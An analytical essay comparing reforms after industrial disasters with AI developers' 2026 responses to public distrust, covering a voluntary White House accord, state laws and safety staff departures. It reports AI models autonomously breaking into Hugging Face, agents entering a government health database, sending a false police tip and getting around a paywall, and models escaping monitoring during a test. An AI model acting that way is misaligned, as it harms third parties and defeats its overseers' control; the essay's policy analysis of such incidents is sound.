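Until 2010, a single federal agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and regulated their safety. On April 20 of that year, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and the blowout caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

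BP had several warnings before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the spill, describes three dangerous accidents at a Scottish refining complex in 2000, an explosion at a Texas refinery that killed 15 workers in 2005, and a large pipeline leak in Alaska in 2006. Yet BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. It had concentrated on preventing injuries to individual workers and neglected the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. An independent expert found progress at BP's American refineries after the Texas explosion, but the safety failures recurred offshore.

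Workers also had reasons to keep quiet. Transocean, the contractor that owned the rig, had its crews surveyed a few weeks before the blowout, and 46 percent of respondents thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

After the spill, the Interior Department split the old agency into one bureau for leasing and another for safety. It also required oil companies to run safety management programs, and in 2016 it tightened its rules on controlling wells. The industry installed capping stacks, which can seal a well after a blowout, in the Gulf, where there had been none. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission, said in 2012 that BP had "significantly improved their game" but criticized Congress for its partisan response (Insurance Journal's *Gulf Oil Spill Commission Criticizes Congress for Inaction* (2012)).

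NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a nuclear industry blog, reported that the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill wanted the oil industry to create a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety organization. The oil industry founded a Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it within the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies.

Some of the government's reforms did not last. The Interior Department loosened parts of the well rules in 2019. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus again (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Congress had never written the split into law, so Burgum didn't need its approval. The department said the merger would improve coordination and preserve existing protections (Bloomberg Government, *US Seeks to Streamline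 Offshore Management in Regulator Overhaul*, 2026). Critics said it removed the separation between promoting drilling and policing it. The administration had also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent (Office of Rep. Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

The Gulf hasn't had another spill of that size, but this is weak evidence that drilling became safer. If such spills happened at random once every 30 years on average, the chance of having none in 16 years would be:

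e^(−16/30) = 0.59

There would be a 59 percent chance of 16 quiet years even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

### Safer companies and trusted companies

INPO probably made nuclear plants safer, but its methods could do little to win over the public. The companies became more open with one another, but INPO keeps its ratings from outsiders so that employees will speak frankly, and it doesn't campaign for nuclear power. In 2008 Barnett and King blamed lasting public concern for the fact that regulators had approved no new American nuclear plants since the accident, though cost was surely part of the reason.

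Responsible Care reassured investors without reducing pollution. Barnett and King examined 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how much other companies' share prices fell, relative to what the market would predict, over the next five days. These are their estimates for an average accident's effect on other companies working in the same part of the chemical industry:

| When the accident happened | Fall in other companies' share prices |
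|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

Bhopal seems to have made investors treat one chemical company's accident as bad news for the whole industry, until the industry association began its Responsible Care safety program. The effect then weakened, mainly for accidents at members' plants. Perhaps investors expected members to have fewer accidents, or perhaps the association had become better at reassuring people after an accident and heading off new rules. But investors care about future profits, so their reactions don't show that people living near chemical plants felt any safer.

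After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the new citizens' councils gave people more reason to trust tanker oversight than to trust Exxon. Reilly's praise for BP's conduct doesn't show that Gulf residents trusted the company again.

### When a crisis leads to lasting improvement

The four responses differed in who could punish a careless company, what outsiders could check, and how easily someone could evade or reverse them.

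| Response | Who could punish a careless company | What outsiders could check | How easy it was to evade or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | The NRC, the insurer and other utilities | The NRC could see some of the work, but the public could not | Hard for a utility that is already a member, easier for a new company that never joins |
| Responsible Care | Almost nobody under the program itself | Toxic emissions, because of a separate law | Easy to join without changing much |
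| Oil Pollution Act | Courts and the Coast Guard | Whether a ship had a double hull | Hard, because it was a law and changed the ships themselves |
| Offshore reform | The safety bureau | Equipment and safety programs, but not easily a company's culture | The secretary could undo the split by order |

King and Lenox think self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". The contrast between INPO in nuclear power and Responsible Care in chemicals supports their view, although the two industries also differed in other ways. INPO had only a few companies to watch, and its members gained directly from running their plants better. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. The chemical industry had many more companies, and cutting pollution often cost them money.

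There are also few frontier AI developers, and each could suffer for the others' failures. That gives them a reason to police one another, but chemical companies in the Responsible Care program had the same reason and did not cut pollution faster than their competitors.

A fast response may also be easier to reverse. The offshore regulator was split within about a year, while replacing single-hull tankers took decades. Reformers who expect public attention to fade therefore have good reason to seek a law or a physical change while the crisis still gives them influence.

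Four famous disasters are a poor sample of industrial accidents. People remember them partly because large reforms followed. BP's earlier accidents show that a serious warning can fail to prevent the next disaster. The responses described here were also all American, even though the Bhopal deaths were in India. A better test would cover every serious accident in several industries and countries, including those that led to no changes.

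## How distrust has affected AI safety rules

Distrust of AI developers helped produce a voluntary safety accord in September 2026 and has made a federal safety law more likely, but it has not yet produced one. The main state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, began as bills written before that summer's crisis. Competition and increasingly capable models explain much of what changed inside the companies.

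### From July to December 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the models, one of which was still unreleased. It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously" (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, 2026).

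More cases came out in September and October. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several from news reports: an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and another got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The cases varied greatly in seriousness, but they showed that the problem was not confined to OpenAI.

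Some of the companies' own staff also raised alarms. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging safety-minded staff to leave the leading labs.

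On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised four steps, including internal controls, an independent auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee at each company to review the findings. The signers added that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Earlier that day, Trump had promised not to support "guardrails" or other limits on AI.

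At about the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers then sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term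 interests. OpenAI answered that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to keep an evaluator well informed. OpenAI has not publicly explained what the three shared or with whom, so outsiders can't tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or punished the three for being candid.

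Nine days after Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, alleging that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. A victory would constrain developers far more than anything else that happened in 2026, but for the nonprofits to win, a court would have to apply a general law on business practices to the development of a whole technology.

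On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself even though it warned that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. Anthropic still raised over $81 billion, the most ever in a public share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

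The White House published the accord's first deadlines on December 3. Each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene the board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

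These events are only partly a legitimacy crisis. Developers lost political allies and now face a lawsuit that could stop their work. But general opinion of AI had recovered by early October, and investors were eager to buy into a company that prominent scientists had just called unsafe.

### Three state laws that came first

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main American laws on the safety of frontier models. Most of this comparison is supported by summaries from the trade publication The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster.

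| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Large developers must publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They must report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| They must hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

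All three laws require developers to tell the public how they manage the worst risks, but let them decide most of what their frameworks contain. Only Illinois requires someone outside the company to check. California also protects employees who report dangers. That protection matters more after the OpenAI dismissals, although nobody has shown that it covers what those three researchers did.

The laws may help less in a case like Hugging Face than their deadlines suggest. SB 53 was already in force in July. It requires developers to report a loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody may not count, unless the model deceived its own developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and the nonprofits say OpenAI took days to notice this one.

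The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, about 0.001 percent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale. A developer probably risks more harm from what a report reveals than from the fine for not filing it.

None of the three laws is a response to the events that began in July 2026. California passed SB 53 as a compromise after its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Illinois law is the least clear case because the governor signed it in the same month as OpenAI's disclosure. But the state's legislators normally finish their bills by the end of May, so they had probably approved the audits before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the incident.

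Older distrust may still have helped, since most Americans already lacked confidence in AI companies in 2024 and legislators knew it. But that pressure builds slowly, which is different from a sudden crisis opening the way for new law. The order of events even suggests that legislation influenced the crisis response, since legislators had been proposing outside audits for two years before the White House accord included them as a voluntary commitment.

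### What Congress and Britain may do next

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that AI "does not seem to have *decided* people's votes" outside some local races and ballot measures. Hashim still thinks the election results will determine what happens to AI, and that strong AI legislation is now much more likely.

A safety law would still need either Trump's consent or many Republicans willing to defy him. On the morning after the election, Hashim projected that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than Democrats would have. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so supporters would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

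Several proposals predate the crisis. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, proposed protection for AI whistleblowers. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced models to a government testing program before release. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If either passes in 2027, it may be because the crisis increased support for an existing idea.

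Congress can investigate without the president's approval. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists investigations, spending negotiations and the power to block nominees among the tools Democrats gained. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A committee could demand the records that OpenAI and its dismissed researchers disagree about. This would produce more openness in a few months than a new law might in years.

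A federal law could also weaken the rules. Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded by investors and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, wants one federal law to override state laws (Gage, 2026, in *The AI Factions*). Republicans might accept new federal duties in exchange for this override. The benefit to the public would depend on whether the federal law kept something like Illinois's audits.

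Britain's response has also been cautious. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact, which no country has to accept, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

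Burnham mainly argued from AI's capabilities, warning that it might soon begin improving itself without human direction. Public anger may have made the speech more attractive, but the British public had been wary of AI for some time without a law being passed. The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, which delays binding rules again.

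### What changed inside the companies

Companies can change their safety practices because distrust makes a change politically useful, because competition makes caution a disadvantage, or because a more capable model creates a danger that the old precautions don't cover. These are the most likely main causes of six changes.

| Change | When it began | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own | February 2026 | Competition |
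| OpenAI monitored its AI agents more closely | After July | Capability |
| Outside evaluators got deeper access | Before July, then expanded | Capability, then distrust |
| Six companies signed the accord | September | Distrust |
| AI companies' backers spent heavily on elections | Before July | Expected regulation |
| Anthropic redacted evidence about its research | November | Competition |

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause training or release if a model became more dangerous than its protections could handle, whatever its rivals did. In February it dropped the promise to pause alone, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. The reasoning is coherent, since a pause by one careful company may let a careless one take the lead. But it also makes the promise worthless in the situation the company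 wrote it for, because competitors will nearly always carry on.

The July incident came five months after the change, so it can't have caused it. The change did add to distrust, though. Critics cited it as evidence against the company in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) and in the statement itself. The signers wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", but "quietly" is unfair, since the company had explained the decision to a national magazine.

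OpenAI's closer monitoring seems to have been more a fix for a failure than a response to distrust. The models had broken out during a test, and METR and Redwood's reviewers later found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In October OpenAI wrote that it now monitored every such training run and every evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI had lost track of its own agents, so it would have had reason to make this change even if nobody outside the company had heard about the problem.

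The timing of that review is also evidence against public anger as the cause. It began on July 21, the day the incident became public, and OpenAI is unlikely to have arranged that much access within hours, though it may have expected the bad publicity. METR had already done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March, but the invitation to stay permanently came only in September, when Dario Amodei was also calling for slower development. Distrust is a more plausible part of the explanation for that invitation.

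The accord is the clearest effect of distrust. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump also said that the executives had agreed to respond to opposition to data centers with more money for local schools or steps to lower energy costs. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. So the accord may have been meant both to calm the public and to make a law seem unnecessary.

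OpenAI may also have slowed some of its work. It halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that "we are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". He said the company had to be able to make confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". This is the best evidence so far that public opinion affects what a developer trains, but it is weak. Altman named no canceled training run, he was speaking on the day of the accord, and a company that has just had a serious accident has reasons to be careful apart from public opinion.

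Political spending began before the crisis. By November 6, political groups focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the elections, by Gage's count. Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Developers were on both sides. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, while Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future. The AI groups began changing their tactics as bipartisan opposition grew, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

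Secrecy has more than one cause. Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence out of the November report, saying rivals could use it. The OpenAI dismissals are harder to explain. They could reflect fear of embarrassment after Hugging Face, which would fit the researchers' account, or fear of leaks to competitors, which would fit the company's.

### Does public anger help?

Supporters of public pressure can argue that developers will do too little about safety unless someone penalizes neglect, because safety measures take money and time and mostly benefit people who never pay the company anything. Voters can bring about such penalties by pressuring politicians, who can then pressure companies. Experts had asked for outside audits for years, but the leading companies jointly promised them only after the public had become frightened.

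The dates support this. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and five weeks before an election. It had no deadlines until a month after the industry's allies lost that election. The president opposed guardrails but still signed a document that raises the possibility of writing the steps into law.

The election results also gave politicians a reason to be afraid. Most of the Republicans whom AI industry groups supported lost, and Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports. Gage found that two groups critical of the industry had opposed 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. That record is less impressive than it sounds. If each of them had a 90 percent chance of losing anyway, the chance that all would lose is:

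0.9¹¹ = 0.31

A national swing moves many races at once, which would make a clean sweep even more likely. But politicians may believe the money worked, and that belief could affect their votes even if it is false.

Anger has also brought together people who had little in common. Researchers who fear extinction signed the November statement alongside the head of the Authors Guild and several novelists, who complain that developers took their work. One signer runs Irreplaceable, which shares its name with the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit, and another helped found the Heat Initiative, a child safety group that is also suing. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, signed the statement about Anthropic although the models that had broken into his company were OpenAI's. People who feel that AI companies have taken something from them can provide the numbers that specialists in catastrophic risk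 lack.

Public anger achieved less than the accord suggests. Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already doing some of what it requires, or had promised to before. So far, distrust has been better at getting companies to make promises than at getting them to commit to anything new.

### Does it do harm?

Critics of the backlash can argue that voters are angry about electricity bills and data centers because these are more visible than the chance that a model will escape control. A politician who wants to satisfy those voters will therefore lower power prices and act on data centers, then claim to have dealt with AI while the dangerous research continues.

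Voters passed dozens of local measures on data centers in November, none of which could have regulated how a company tests a model. At a meeting in Washington about rogue AI, participants also discussed money for schools. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity. Developers with poor safety practices face no comparable threat. Trump suggested that continued opposition would force data centers overseas, where American rules might not reach them.

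But the visible grievances haven't displaced other concerns. The lawsuit and the November statement are both about losing control of AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that a public campaign called Team Human started in the autumn to demand an international agreement to slow AI down. A shortage of computing power would slow dangerous research along with everything else, even if most voters were thinking about their bills.

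Public anger could also discredit safety work. If people come to see every warning and test as marketing, a company gains nothing by being careful. In the introduction to the November statement, the organizers write that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but they single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". A rival that had promised less would have faced less of this criticism, so executives could conclude that the safest course is to make no promises.

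The signers, many of whom do safety research for a living, would reply that they are attacking a reputation, not the research. False reassurance also does harm, because it can persuade legislators that rules are unnecessary. Their argument is reasonable, and later evidence slightly supports it. Two weeks after the statement, Anthropic and five other companies accepted new deadlines for audits and controls. Nobody has pointed to a developer that withdrew a safety promise because of the criticism, although three weeks is a short time to look.

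Companies could also respond by saying less about risk, since the nonprofits built much of their case from executives' own warnings. They quote a 2015 essay in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". They also cite a warning in Anthropic's November securities filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. After reading the complaint, lawyers would probably advise executives to be vaguer. Securities law limits how vague they can be, because a company that sells shares must tell investors about serious risks. But it doesn't cover private companies in the same way, or what an engineer writes to an evaluator.

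The loss of careful staff would be the most serious harm, because outsiders can't replace people who know how the systems work. Bengio's advice to leave could contribute to that loss. If many careful people quit together, a company might have to change its behavior or lose the ability to compete, but if only a few quit, their replacements may worry less. Nobody has counted how many people followed his advice.

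Of the five people known to have left, Coxon and Robinson did so because of what they saw inside their companies, and their warnings then fed public anger. OpenAI dismissed the other three. All five cases better fit the view that disputes within the companies become public when staff lose confidence in internal channels, and they don't show that public anger drove people out. Public distrust could even protect those who stay, because a company that fires a safety researcher can now expect national news coverage.

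So far, there is more evidence that public anger helps AI safety than that it harms it. The one large exception is that anger has already diverted attention toward data centers. Damage to safety work, candor and staffing is plausible but mostly a forecast.

### Which predictions from past industries fit?

A disaster might make laws easier to pass, lead companies to police one another, produce promises that nobody enforces, or make companies defensive. The AI record best fits the third outcome, unenforced promises. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the White House's accord with AI developers as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years, the accord has a public commitment, a list of practices and no penalty for ignoring them.

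Unlike the accord, which plans audits, the chemical industry's Responsible Care program required no outside check for its first 16 years. But certification seems to have done little to reduce accidents once the industry adopted it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord's audits and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from strict requirements, but the question is still a good one because each developer will hire its own auditor.

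The voluntary accord between Trump and AI companies includes little mutual policing. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). But the companies agreed to steps that concern their own controls, auditors and boards. None of these steps sends one company's engineers to inspect another, as nuclear utilities do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and no insurer or regulator backs the findings.

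AI developers do seem to have a motive to form a body like INPO. Four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the nonprofits sued four other developers as well. But AI developers compete much more directly than electric utilities did when they founded INPO, since the utilities mostly served separate territories. A developer could lose its lead by letting a rival's engineers study an unreleased model, whereas a utility gives up little by letting them study a reactor.

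It is too early to judge the prediction about new laws. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and 17 months from OpenAI's disclosure would be December 2027. The chemical industry's first major disclosure law came almost two years after Bhopal. If Congress has passed no safety law by the middle of 2028, the comparison with those disasters will look weak. The July incident also killed nobody, so it may resemble BP's earlier accidents, which led to little reform, more than the disasters that led to major reform.

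The dismissals and redactions are some evidence of defensiveness, but developers also opened up in 2026. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident within about six weeks, and Anthropic let evaluators work inside the company. Developers have become more open to reviewers they choose, on terms they set, but they still control what everyone else may learn.
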